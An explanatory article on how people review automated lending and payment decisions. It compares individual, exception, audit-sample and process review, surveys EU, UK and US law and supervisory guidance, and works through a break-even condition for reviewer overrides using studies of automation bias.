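# Human review of automated financial decisions: individual cases, exceptions and audit samples

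## Four kinds of human review and the question each one answers

Human review of automated financial decisions means having people check what software has decided or recommended about someone's money. The software may approve or refuse a loan, hold a card payment, match a customer's name against a sanctions list or send an order to an exchange. It often handles more cases than any staff could read, and a fault in it repeats from case to case. *Retail Lending* (2021), a handbook that the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) publishes for its bank examiners, warns that in highly automated lending even a minor error tends to affect many transactions.

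People can review automated financial decisions in four ways. In individual review, a person examines each automated decision or recommendation and confirms or changes it, usually before it takes effect. In exception review, a person examines only the cases that a rule, score or check has flagged, and the rest go through without human review. In an audit sample, someone checks randomly drawn cases to estimate how often the process goes wrong. In process review, someone judges the rules, the model and the controls from totals, trends and comparisons between groups rather than from single cases. "Human oversight" may mean any of these, even though they support quite different conclusions.

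### One loan and one payment

Suppose a customer applies online for a loan without collateral. The software fetches her credit report, computes a score, compares her income with her debts and applies the bank's rules on credit standards, amounts and pricing. According to the OCC, there are four possible results: automatic approval, automatic refusal, a recommendation to approve and a recommendation to refuse. Most applications for unsecured loans are approved or refused automatically, and no one at the bank reads them. Those that receive a recommendation generally go to manual underwriting, where an employee reads the file and decides. If she had offered a car or a house as security, someone would usually have looked at the file anyway, at least to consider the value of the collateral.

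German banks commonly sort applications with a traffic-light system, according to *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary of interview research from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG). Green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow sends the case to a risk analyst, who makes the final decision. Front-desk staff can see the score and pass a case on, but they have no authority to depart from a clear green or red signal. One adviser recalled that he would never have thought the bank could offer a mortgage to parents on parental leave, until a caseworker told him to process their application manually.

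People can also review a loan after the bank has paid it out. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from US lenders, requires them to review closed loans every month. Under its *Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026), the lender randomly draws either 10% of its monthly production or a statistically valid sample, and reviews the full file of each loan drawn. It has 90 days from the month of payout to finish. Fannie Mae's rules for the file review require the reviewer to verify the information the underwriter relied on, so checking that the paperwork is complete is not enough. A risk manager may also read a monthly report of approvals, arrears and losses without opening the applicant's file.

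A card payment goes through much the same stages faster. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which software gives each payment a fraud score, approves it if the score is low, blocks it if the score is high, and sends the ambiguous ones in between to an analyst. Nobody knows at that point which payments are fraudulent. The team finds out later through investigations, customer disputes and chargebacks (reversals of payments that cardholders have contested), and in some cases never finds out, since a blocked payment cannot lead to a chargeback. To learn how the software does on its own, the team therefore has to investigate a random sample of the automatically handled payments. Deng points out that each such audit immediately uses up one review by the same analysts who handle the ambiguous cases, while the evidence from it may take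 weeks or months to mature.

### An invented lender

To compare the four kinds of review, suppose a lender makes 100,000 automated decisions a month and 2,000 of them are wrong. A decision is wrong if a careful person, working from the source documents and the lender's own rules, would have decided otherwise. Whether the borrower repaid doesn't settle this, because borrowers can default on sound loans and repay reckless ones.

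The software flags 5,000 of the decisions. Of these, 1,200 are wrong and 3,800 are false alarms, meaning flags on decisions that were in order. The 95,000 unflagged decisions contain the other 800 wrong ones. A missed error is a wrong decision that the software didn't flag or that a reviewer let through, so the lender has 800 missed errors plus any of the 1,200 flagged errors that reviewers let through.

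A real lender would know only two of these figures, the 100,000 decisions it made and the 5,000 it flagged. Much of the point of review is to find out the rest, and some of the four kinds of review do this better than others.

| | Who chose the case | Chance that it is wrong, at the invented lender | Has the decision taken effect? | What the reviewer may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual review | No one; every case comes | 2% | Usually not | Whether this decision is right |
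| Exception review | A rule, score or check | 24% | Often not, though a compliance alert can concern a past payment | Whether this flagged decision is right; nothing about the unflagged ones |
| Audit sample | Chance | 2% if drawn from all decisions, 0.84% if drawn from the unflagged ones | Usually yes | Roughly how often the process is wrong |
| Process review | No single case | Does not apply | Yes, for the decisions in the totals | Whether the process has shifted, or treats groups differently |

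### What changes when a flag selects the case

Exception review involves the same work as individual review. The analyst with a yellow loan application opens one file, reads it and decides about one applicant, just as she would if the bank sent her every application. The difference is which cases she sees and how often they are wrong. If she saw every case, 2 in 100 would be wrong, compared with 24 in 100 when she sees only the flagged ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the cases she never sees are wrong, but there are so many of them that they contain 40% of all the errors.

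The odds limit what an analyst can infer from her own files. If she finds errors in a quarter of them, she might reasonably suspect that the software performs very badly, when its true error rate is one twelfth of what she sees. She also can't assume that all the errors are fixed once she has corrected the 1,200 wrong decisions in her files, because another 800 remain elsewhere and she can't detect them from the files she has.

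Compliance staff often call an exception an alert. Lenders also use "exception" in another sense. The OCC uses "exceptions to policy" to mean loans that fall outside the bank's own lending criteria. A loan can be an exception in this sense without ever being flagged, or be flagged while fully complying with policy.

An override is a reviewer's change to what the software decided or recommended. Credit departments classify overrides by the applicant's score. In the OCC's terms, a lender makes a high-side override when it refuses someone whose score met the cutoff, and a low-side override when it approves someone whose score did not. An override can be right or wrong. One caseworker may approve a good loan that the software rejected, after seeing that a parent's income has dropped only for the length of a leave. Another may refuse a reliable borrower because the file looks odd. A lender therefore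 cannot tell from the number of overrides alone whether its reviewers are improving its decisions.

### What chance and totals add

With an audit sample, the reviewer again reads single files and may correct the errors she finds, but the main purpose is to estimate how many of the lender's decisions are wrong. For that estimate to be valid, the files must be chosen at random. Under Fannie Mae's rules, the lender's defect rate is based on a random sample. Lenders must also make discretionary selections aimed at loans with a higher potential for error or fraud, but these supplement the random sample and cannot replace it. If the invented lender's auditors drew only from the flagged decisions, they would find about 24% wrong and might report that figure to the board. A random sample of all 100,000 decisions would give a rate near 2%, with a margin of error that depends on the sample size.

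Targeted selection is still useful because it finds far more errors per hour of reading. A lender that suspects a particular broker of inventing incomes should review that broker's loans. But because these loans were chosen for looking suspicious, the lender cannot use the results to judge the rest of its loans.

Process review examines many decisions together rather than single cases. Suppose the invented lender changes its software in March, and the refusal rate for applicants under 25 rises from 30% to 45% in April. An auditor could read a dozen of those refusals and find each one defensible. The rise shows up only when someone compares the two months. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives fairness between groups as an example of what people have to monitor across many decisions, over days or weeks. The totals, however, do not identify individual applicants.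 A manager who sees the rise has a reason to investigate, and perhaps to change a rule for May, but she does not yet know whether the software is at fault or the applicants have changed, or which of April's refusals to reverse.

### Why "in the loop" and "on the loop" are too loose

Writers usually describe human reviewers as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they draw the line in different places, and the three sources below together apply "on the loop" to three of the four kinds of review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places a person who approves each decision in the loop, one who monitors and steps in on exceptions on the loop, and one who reviews aggregate performance over the loop. These definitions leave no obvious place for an audit sample. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) counts periodic review of logs and audits as being on the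 loop. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, define being on the loop as monitoring a system's performance, but their example is a person who resolves the cases that the software flags.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) makes the most careful attempt to repair the distinction between a person in the loop and a person on the loop, based on what would happen if the person did nothing. If no decision could be made, the person is in the loop and acts as a gate, as with an approval button. If the decision would go ahead but the person could stop or change it, the person is on the loop and acts as a switch, as with a short window for a veto. What matters in the paper's account of timing is whether the person can act before the decision takes effect, however long that takes. A lender that holds a day's decisions until someone has looked through them can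 still change those decisions, while a lender that audits them a week after paying out can only change later ones.

This settles when a person can act, but two difficulties remain. The first, which Baum and Laux acknowledge, is that the label depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. The analyst with the yellow application is a gate for that loan, since nothing happens until she decides. For the bank's lending as a whole she looks more like a switch, because most applications go through without her. The second difficulty, more serious for anyone who has to interpret the results, is that the loop vocabulary has no term for how a case reached the reviewer. Suppose one auditor reads closed loan files drawn at random, and another reads files he picked because they looked suspicious. Both have the same causal role in the process, but only the first can estimate the lender's error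 rate.

*Humanwashing* (2026) criticizes AI developers for offering a human in the loop as reassurance with too little examination of what the human does. Baum and Laux give the example of a person who must click "approve" on every decision and does so without judging any of them. She is in the loop by any definition but oversees nothing. The singular "human" in the phrase "human in the loop" is also misleading, at least in lending, where HIIG found that several people act at different stages and none sees the whole process.

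### Six hundred hours

The invented lender has four reviewers, who together have 600 hours a month. Reading one case in full takes 6 minutes. A re-performance, in which the reviewer makes the decision again from the source documents without seeing the original result, takes 15 minutes. These times are also invented, but not unreasonable. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food-benefit payments, assumes 5 minutes to check a flag and also tries 2.5 and 10.

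In 600 hours, the four reviewers can read 6,000 cases or re-perform 2,400. Reading all 100,000 would take 10,000 hours, or 67 reviewers working 150 hours each. If the lender insists that its four reviewers see every case, they will have 21.6 seconds for each one, enough to look at a name, a score and a recommendation, and click. A full reading takes about 17 times as long.

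## Which decisions a person must review one by one

The hypothetical lender has 600 hours to review 100,000 decisions, so it should first find out which ones the law requires a person to review before they take effect. Few decisions fall into this group. EU and UK law mostly entitles customers to a human review on request, which takes far fewer hours than reviewing every case. US credit law entitles customers to the reasons for a refusal but generally not to a human review. The lender must decide for itself which other decisions a person should review.

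### Two ways to comply with the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A firm may still fully automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the firm relies on contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give her own view and to contest the decision.

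A lender can therefore comply in two ways. It can involve a person in every decision, so that none is solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply, or it can automate its decisions under one of the exceptions and review a decision only when the customer asks. The first would take the hypothetical lender far more hours than it has. The hours needed for the second depend on how many customers ask for a review.

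Human review of every decision works only if the reviewer has some influence on the result. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in joint guidelines of 2018 that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A firm can't escape Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply whatever the software produces. If the adviser at a German bank sees a red signal and has no authority to depart from it, the refusal is solely automated, however long the adviser and the customer discuss it. The invented lender's four reviewers would have the authority, but with 21.6 seconds per case they could hardly consider all the relevant data.

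Relying on the contract exception is also risky, because it isn't clear that automation is ever "necessary" for a loan that an employee could have assessed. The 2018 guidelines interpret "necessary" strictly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment that would let a firm rely on the exception even if a person could have made the decision.

### When the score is already the decision

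Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies. Until 2023, an agency could argue that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, argued this in case C-634/21. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to erase allegedly wrong entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

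On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's view and held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court was worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant would then have to ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank doesn't know how the agency computed the score, and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

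The Court didn't define how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the Court didn't need to set a threshold for lenders who depart from the score more often. It also left the German court to decide whether national law validly authorised the scoring.

Under the judgment, human review at the end of the process may come too late. Suppose a bank employee reads every application but refuses nearly everyone whose purchased score is below 600. Although the employee decides each case, the agency that sold the score has still made an automated decision and needs one of the three exceptions. This changes only if the employee gives real weight to the rest of the file and sometimes departs from the score because of it. When a lender computes its own score, there is no separate agency, and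 the question is again whether the lender's employee has any influence on the decision.

### Consumer credit, the UK and the AI Act

Article 18 of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR in that it applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The consumer can then obtain an explanation of the assessment, give their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell refused applicants about this right. So a bank that has an employee decide every loan to avoid Article 22 still needs people to handle requests for review. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages.

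In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version of the GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's circumstances or behaviour. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" further, though ministers may do so by regulation. It also allows more automation than the GDPR, because a firm generally doesn't need one of the three exceptions unless it uses sensitive data such as health records. The firm must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The SCHUFA judgment doesn't bind British courts, because it came after the UK had left the EU's legal order.

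Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems, but they don't require a person to approve each credit score, though Article 14 is easily mistaken for a duty to review every case. High-risk systems include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, but the credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Under Article 14, the developer must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without weighing the evidence against it. Under Article 26, the lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For certain systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features,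 the Act normally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no similar rule for loans.

Article 14 was due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and the date for credit scoring is now 2 December 2027.

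### Reasons without review in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a US lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. A stated reason should be something like "income insufficient for the amount of credit requested", since saying only that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. If the lender has misread her payslip, she may find out from the stated reason.

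She still can't make anyone at the lender review the refusal. If it relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her get a free copy and dispute errors with the credit agency, which normally has 30 days to investigate. Correcting the report doesn't change the refusal. She can apply again, and the same software may then approve her without an employee reading either application.

| Law | Decisions it covers | Human review | Applies from |
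|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | On request, if the firm relies on contract or consent | 25 May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | On request | 20 November 2026 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | On request | 5 February 2026 |
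| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems, including credit scoring of individuals | No review of each case, but people must be able to oversee and override the system | 2 December 2027 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit and similar adverse decisions | None, but the applicant can learn the reasons | Already in force |

### What supervisors recommend

Financial supervisors have written more about when a person should approve a decision, though they too leave most of the choice to firms. The main international text is the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, published a draft in June and the final version on 15 October. Its recommendations are not binding.

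The draft describes human approval of every decision as suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, such as when an insurer approves a health claim. It lists appeals against loan refusals as a separate form of oversight. It is stricter about AI agents, software that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. If agents handle payments, especially with customers' money, it suggests that one or two people approve each payment above a certain value. It also raises the option of giving agents no access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the transaction. It suggests human approval for high-risk actions too, and for steps outside the scope that people originally gave the agent.

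The final version of the Financial Stability Board's report is firmer on agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the Board now calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses and tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. The Board also dropped a line about treating agents as "synthetic employees" and now warns that they may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the report's warning that an agent's capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. An approval trigger may therefore become too loose over time, even if nobody changes it.

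The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank, issued guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions on 7 October 2026. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that human oversight is one of several controls that institutions should apply in proportion to the risk, and that each institution should work out how best to meet the guidelines' expectations. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* adds that credit decisions call for closer scrutiny and stronger controls than software that proofreads emails. Institutions should have governance and risk assessment in place from 7 October 2027 and controls over the life of a system from 7 October 2028, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence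 Risk Management*.

A separate MAS white paper on AI agents proposes a framework for how firms authorise an agent's actions, when a person steps in and what firms record at each decision. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* describes one use in payments, where agents carry out routine transactions within limits that people have set beforehand. A person approves the limits instead of each payment.

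So a bank that follows the Board or MAS still has to decide where to set its own triggers. Setting them too low is expensive. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter in The Business Times, Wei You Pan, a technology officer at the database vendor MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's AI customer-service agent. The estimate covers a single agent, and a vendor has an interest in less oversight, but the point about cost is surely right.

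### Four questions for the cases the law leaves open

Pan suggests deciding by customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. The first three are sensible, but uncertainty is a poor guide on its own. A system may be uncertain about an applicant because the file contains almost nothing, in which case an analyst who reads the same file will be uncertain too. It is more useful to ask whether the analyst knows, or could find out, something that the system doesn't. This gives four questions:

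1. How much harm would a wrong decision do?
2. Can the firm reverse it, and undo its effects?
3. Does the reviewer have information that the system lacks, or a way to get it?
4. Is there time to use that information before the decision takes effect?

A firm has more need of a safeguard when a wrong decision could do serious harm or be hard to reverse. Whether a human reviewer can provide that safeguard depends on the information and time the reviewer has. A bank might face a huge, irreversible loss and still gain nothing from individual review, because the reviewer sees only what the software saw or has ten seconds to respond. It should then look for another safeguard, such as a lower limit or a delay.

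Wrongly refusing a loan can leave someone without a car she needs for work. The lender can reverse the refusal the next week, but the car may have been sold by then. There is usually time for a review, so the need for one depends on whether the reviewer can add information that might change the decision. An analyst may recognise that a drop in income is temporary, or can phone and ask. If the applicant has no income and three loans in arrears, a second look at the same file is unlikely to change anything. Individual review therefore makes sense for refusals near the cutoff and for files with an unusual circumstance that a question could clear up. For other refusals, review on request is enough, and lenders in the EU and the UK will usually have to offer it.

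Suppose a bank's software freezes a customer's current account because €9,000 has arrived from abroad. If the money came from selling a used car, she may miss her rent for no reason, and the harm grows every day. The bank can unfreeze the account in a minute, but it can't undo an eviction notice or a missed wage payment. An analyst can ask for the contract of sale, which the software doesn't have. But the bank can't wait for this before freezing the account, because a real criminal could empty it in minutes, and sanctions law requires a bank to freeze a listed person's assets without waiting. The software should therefore freeze the account at once, and a person should then review each freeze individually within hours.

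A bank shouldn't have anyone review small card payments one by one. Suppose the software declines a €15 payment at a petrol station, and the annoyed customer pays with another card. An analyst would have only a second or two to decide and would know no more about the purchase than the software does. The customer knows whether the payment was hers, so the bank can send her a message to ask. If the software wrongly declines 50,000 such payments, they may add up to serious harm, but the bank will find that problem through samples and totals.

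**A large transfer to a new payee.** A customer of many years sends €40,000 to an account she has never paid before. If a fraudster has talked her into it, she may lose her savings, and the bank will probably not get the money back once it has moved through two or three more accounts. An analyst who phones her can ask who gave her the account number and whether anyone told her to lie to the bank. None of this appears in the payment data the software uses. The case for individual review is very strong, provided there is time. UK rules let a bank delay a payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. An instant payment in euros, however, has to arrive within ten seconds. That is too little time to investigate, but the bank can reject a suspicious payment and talk to the customer before she tries again.

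### What a wrongly refused applicant can do

One might object that samples and totals don't help most of the people the software has wronged. Suppose the invented lender audits a random sample of 400 decisions a month. It will find about 8 wrong ones and can correct them. The other 1,992 wrong decisions will stand, and a good estimate of the error rate doesn't help the applicants who were wrongly refused.

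A person need not review every refusal, even though the objection is correct about samples. Suppose 30,000 of the lender's decisions are refusals and 1,000 of these are wrong. Reading all 30,000 in full would take 3,000 hours, five times what the lender has. If it offers appeals instead, and 20% of the wrongly refused applicants and 5% of the rightly refused appeal, it receives 1,650 appeals, of which 200 are justified. Reading them takes 165 hours, or about 410 if the reviewers re-perform each decision. About 12% of the appeals are justified, compared with 3% of all refusals, because applicants often know things about their own finances that the lender doesn't.

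Human review of a refusal works only if the applicant learns why the lender refused her. In case C-203/22, on an automated credit assessment, the EU Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. The Court suggested that telling the applicant how different data would have changed the result may help. The reviewer must also be willing to look at new evidence, since running the same data through the same software will produce the same refusal.

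Even then, 800 of the 1,000 wrongly refused applicants in this example never appeal. They may assume that the computer was right, be too busy, or take a more expensive loan elsewhere. The lender also can't estimate its error rate from the appeals, because they aren't a random sample. Some customers can't appeal effectively. If a bank has frozen an account and filed a suspicious activity report, which US institutions must do when they suspect financial crime, the law forbids it to tell the customer about the report. And nobody appeals against a loan that the lender should have refused, at least until the borrower finds she can't repay it.

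## Reviewing a single automated recommendation

A reviewer may receive a file because the law requires human review, because the customer has appealed or because the software has flagged it. She has one applicant's documents and one recommendation, which she must confirm or change. She improves the lender's decisions only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces, which is difficult when most recommendations are right.

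### From the documents to the decision

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) reports a case from an adviser at a German bank. A man had accepted a severance offer shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months, and the severance pay was enough to support him until then. The bank's rating system could not take this into account. It treated him as having no income, so it would always recommend against a loan.

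Suppose his application reaches an analyst with a recommendation to refuse. She first reads the evidence, which includes the severance agreement, the pension notice and bank statements. The severance comes to €45,000 after tax, he and his wife spend €2,900 a month, and the new loan would add €350 a month. They need €32,500 for the ten months until the pension starts, which leaves €12,500. She then forms her own view, which is that the couple can pay during those months and, based on the pension notice, afterwards too.

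Next she compares her view with the recommendation and looks for where they differ. Here she can find the difference in one field, where the software lists income as zero.

She must then decide whether the difference justifies an override, which is usually the hardest step. It's easy in this file because she has a document that the software didn't use and that bears directly on whether the couple can repay. The same adviser described colleagues in the credit department who turn down a sound-looking customer because the bank once had a default in that customer's sector. They too disagree with the software, but they have no information about the customer that the software lacked. If the sector is risky, the bank can see that from its figures for all borrowers in the sector, and one remembered default adds very little.

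Finally, the reviewer records her reason in enough detail that a colleague can check it against the documents. "Customer seems reliable" is too vague to check. A better entry is "Income field shows zero; severance agreement covers ten months; pension notice on file", which may also lead someone to notice that the application form needs another field.

### What changes when the recommendation comes first

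This analyst formed her view before she considered the recommendation. If her screen had shown "refuse" before she opened the first document, she would probably have asked whether anything in the file was strong enough to justify contradicting the software, rather than whether the couple could repay. The zero in the income field would then have looked like confirmation, and she might have stopped reading before she got to the severance agreement. Accepting the recommendation is also easier, because it takes a click, whereas an override needs a written reason and will have her name on it if the loan goes bad.

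The analyst can show automation bias by not looking for evidence against the recommendation, or by finding the severance agreement and assuming the software already allowed for it. But if she has read the file and found nothing against the recommendation, confirming it isn't automation bias. She has done her job, even if the recommendation later turns out to be wrong.

The order in which reviewers see a recommendation and give their own judgement seems to matter. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants in simulated criminal cases, with support from what they believed was an AI system. Some received the support before giving their own judgement and others afterwards. Incorrect support affected people's judgements, particularly when it came first.

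More worryingly, Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found that reviewers intervened less often when the error was large than when it was small. They asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict how other people had done in a maths test, using short personal profiles. The students could take an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and the researchers had picked the two sets of estimates to be almost identical. Some students had to accept the estimate, while others could adjust it. Those who could adjust it also tended to make smaller changes to the worst estimates. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the two researchers' article on Oxford Law Blogs, adds that the adjustments made the final estimates less accurate overall, although the loss was not statistically significant where the advice came from the model.

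These were students with no expertise in the task, and no one's loan depended on their answers, but a plausible explanation for the result would apply to lenders too. The students saw the same sort of short profile that the model used. A badly misleading profile probably led both to a wrong estimate, and the student had no way of noticing that the model's was far off. An analyst who has a severance agreement to read is much better able to notice such an error than one who sees only the same income field as the software.

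Better software may also make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua argues from a formal model that people have less reason to stay attentive as AI improves, so a person working with a very good system can get worse results than a person working with a mediocre one. He tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 CVs. High volume and rare errors also make it harder to stay attentive.

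A lender can have the analyst enter a provisional decision before she sees the recommendation. This takes longer, since she can't skip to the part of the file that the software flags as important. She may also become attached to her own first answer. But she will know when her decision differs from the recommendation.

### The break-even condition

Reviewers can make two kinds of mistake, so a lender needs two measures. The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions under review that the reviewer corrects. The wrongful override rate is the share of correct decisions under review that she changes for the worse.

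Let *e* be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful override rate. Among *N* decisions, *N* × *e* are wrong, and the reviewer corrects *N* × *e* × *c* of them. The remaining *N* × (1 − *e*) are right, and she spoils *N* × (1 − *e*) × *w*. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, review helps only when the first number exceeds the second:

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

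Suppose the invented lender could afford enough reviewers to read all 100,000 decisions, of which 2,000 are wrong. The reviewers correct half of the wrong decisions and wrongly change only 3% of the 98,000 right ones. They fix 1,000 errors but introduce 2,940, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 2,000 to 3,940.

If the reviewers caught half the errors, they would have to keep their wrongful override rate to about 1% to break even. Catching more errors wouldn't be enough on its own, because even if they caught all 2,000, they would still wrongly override 2,940 correct recommendations.

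The condition can also be written as *c* / *w* > (1 − *e*) / *e*. To meet it at a 2% error rate, a reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Highest wrongful override rate at which review breaks even, with a 50% catch rate | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to change a wrong decision than a right one |
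|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 99 |
| 2% | 1.0% | 49 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 19 |
| 10% | 5.6% | 9 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 4 |

The more accurate the software is, the better its reviewers have to be at telling its wrong decisions from its right ones. A team that was useful when the software got one decision in ten wrong may do harm after an upgrade, even if the team is as skilled as before. Reviewers who are sent only flagged cases don't need to be as discriminating, because a much larger share of those decisions are wrong.

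Put more simply, the condition is that more than half of all overrides must be right. The invented lender's reviewers make 3,940 overrides, and only 1,000, about a quarter, are improvements. The condition also gives a rough test that doesn't require knowing the catch rate. If 2% of decisions are wrong, at most 2% can be rightly overridden, so a team that overrides more than 4% must be doing more harm than good, however sure its members are of each case.

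The two mistakes rarely cause equal losses, and the formula can account for this. If leaving an error in place causes *k* times the loss of spoiling a correct decision, the left-hand side is multiplied by *k*, and the reviewers above break even when *k* is 2.94. Deciding whose losses to count is harder. A lender that wrongly refuses a good borrower loses some interest, while the borrower may lose much more. If the lender counts only its own losses, it will be too relaxed about overrides that turn approvals into refusals. The formula also leaves out the reviewers' pay, so a real lender would need to do somewhat better than break even.

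### When professionals distrust good advice

People who worry about human review tend to focus on automation bias, which lowers the catch rate. They pay less attention to the wrongful override rate, though wrongful overrides cause most of the harm when error rates are low. Reviewers raise this rate when they reject advice that is better than their own judgement, a habit known as algorithm aversion.

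The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a lot of this among professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants for jobs and loans in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). Those playing borrowers received a stake worth about €4, which tripled in value, and could pay back as much or as little as they liked. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would pay back most. The discriminatory version's inputs included gender and nationality, which the fair version left out.

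In the main part of the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some chose alone, some with the fair AI and some with the discriminatory one. Those with an AI saw its grade for every characteristic and its overall grade, and they knew that relying on the discriminatory version could lead them to discriminate. The researchers paid the bankers according to how much one of their chosen borrowers returned.

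Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Yet even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. As a result, those with an AI earned no more than those without one. They were also no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

Although these reviewers were independent-minded, they did not resist a biased system. Professionals who chose alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the discriminatory AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and the low rate of agreement supports them. But reviewers can evidently adopt a system's bias even when they follow its advice too little to benefit from it.

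This result may not apply to loan officers at work. The professionals had six facts about each applicant and no documents to check or questions to ask. The only thing they could know that the AI didn't was whatever they had learned from experience about how strangers behave in a game played for a few euros, so it is not surprising that they did not improve on a model trained on that same game. In follow-up interviews, participants said their strength was judging a person's particular situation, which the experiment gave them little chance to do. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

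In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank and found that giving a human banker the final say over AI-generated investment advice did not lower the quality of the advice.

### Information that the software lacks

The most encouraging evidence from lending comes from reviewers who had more information. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) describes a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. The researchers varied how much information loan officers saw and whether the AI's recommendation came with an explanation. The smaller set of information had 12 facts about an applicant, such as income, home ownership and payment history. The larger set added about 60 more, including online shopping, phone use and spending on games.

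*Better together* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2025) reports that nearly 12.8% of the company's loans had defaulted before it introduced AI. Officers with rich information and no AI reduced the default rate to 10.6%, while the AI alone, with the same information, reduced it to 5.2%. Officers who had the rich information and also saw the AI's explanations reduced it to 3.1%. Officers improved on the AI's decisions only when they had both the rich information and the explanations.

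The explanations seem to have worked by making the officers think again. Lu and Zhang found that officers connected facts the explanations revealed with others they had overlooked, and sometimes corrected the AI. For example, the AI had treated online gaming as an important sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men because they play more. By reconsidering, the officers reduced the resulting gender gap. The default rates call for a little caution, since a lender can also lower its default rate by refusing more people, including some who would have repaid.

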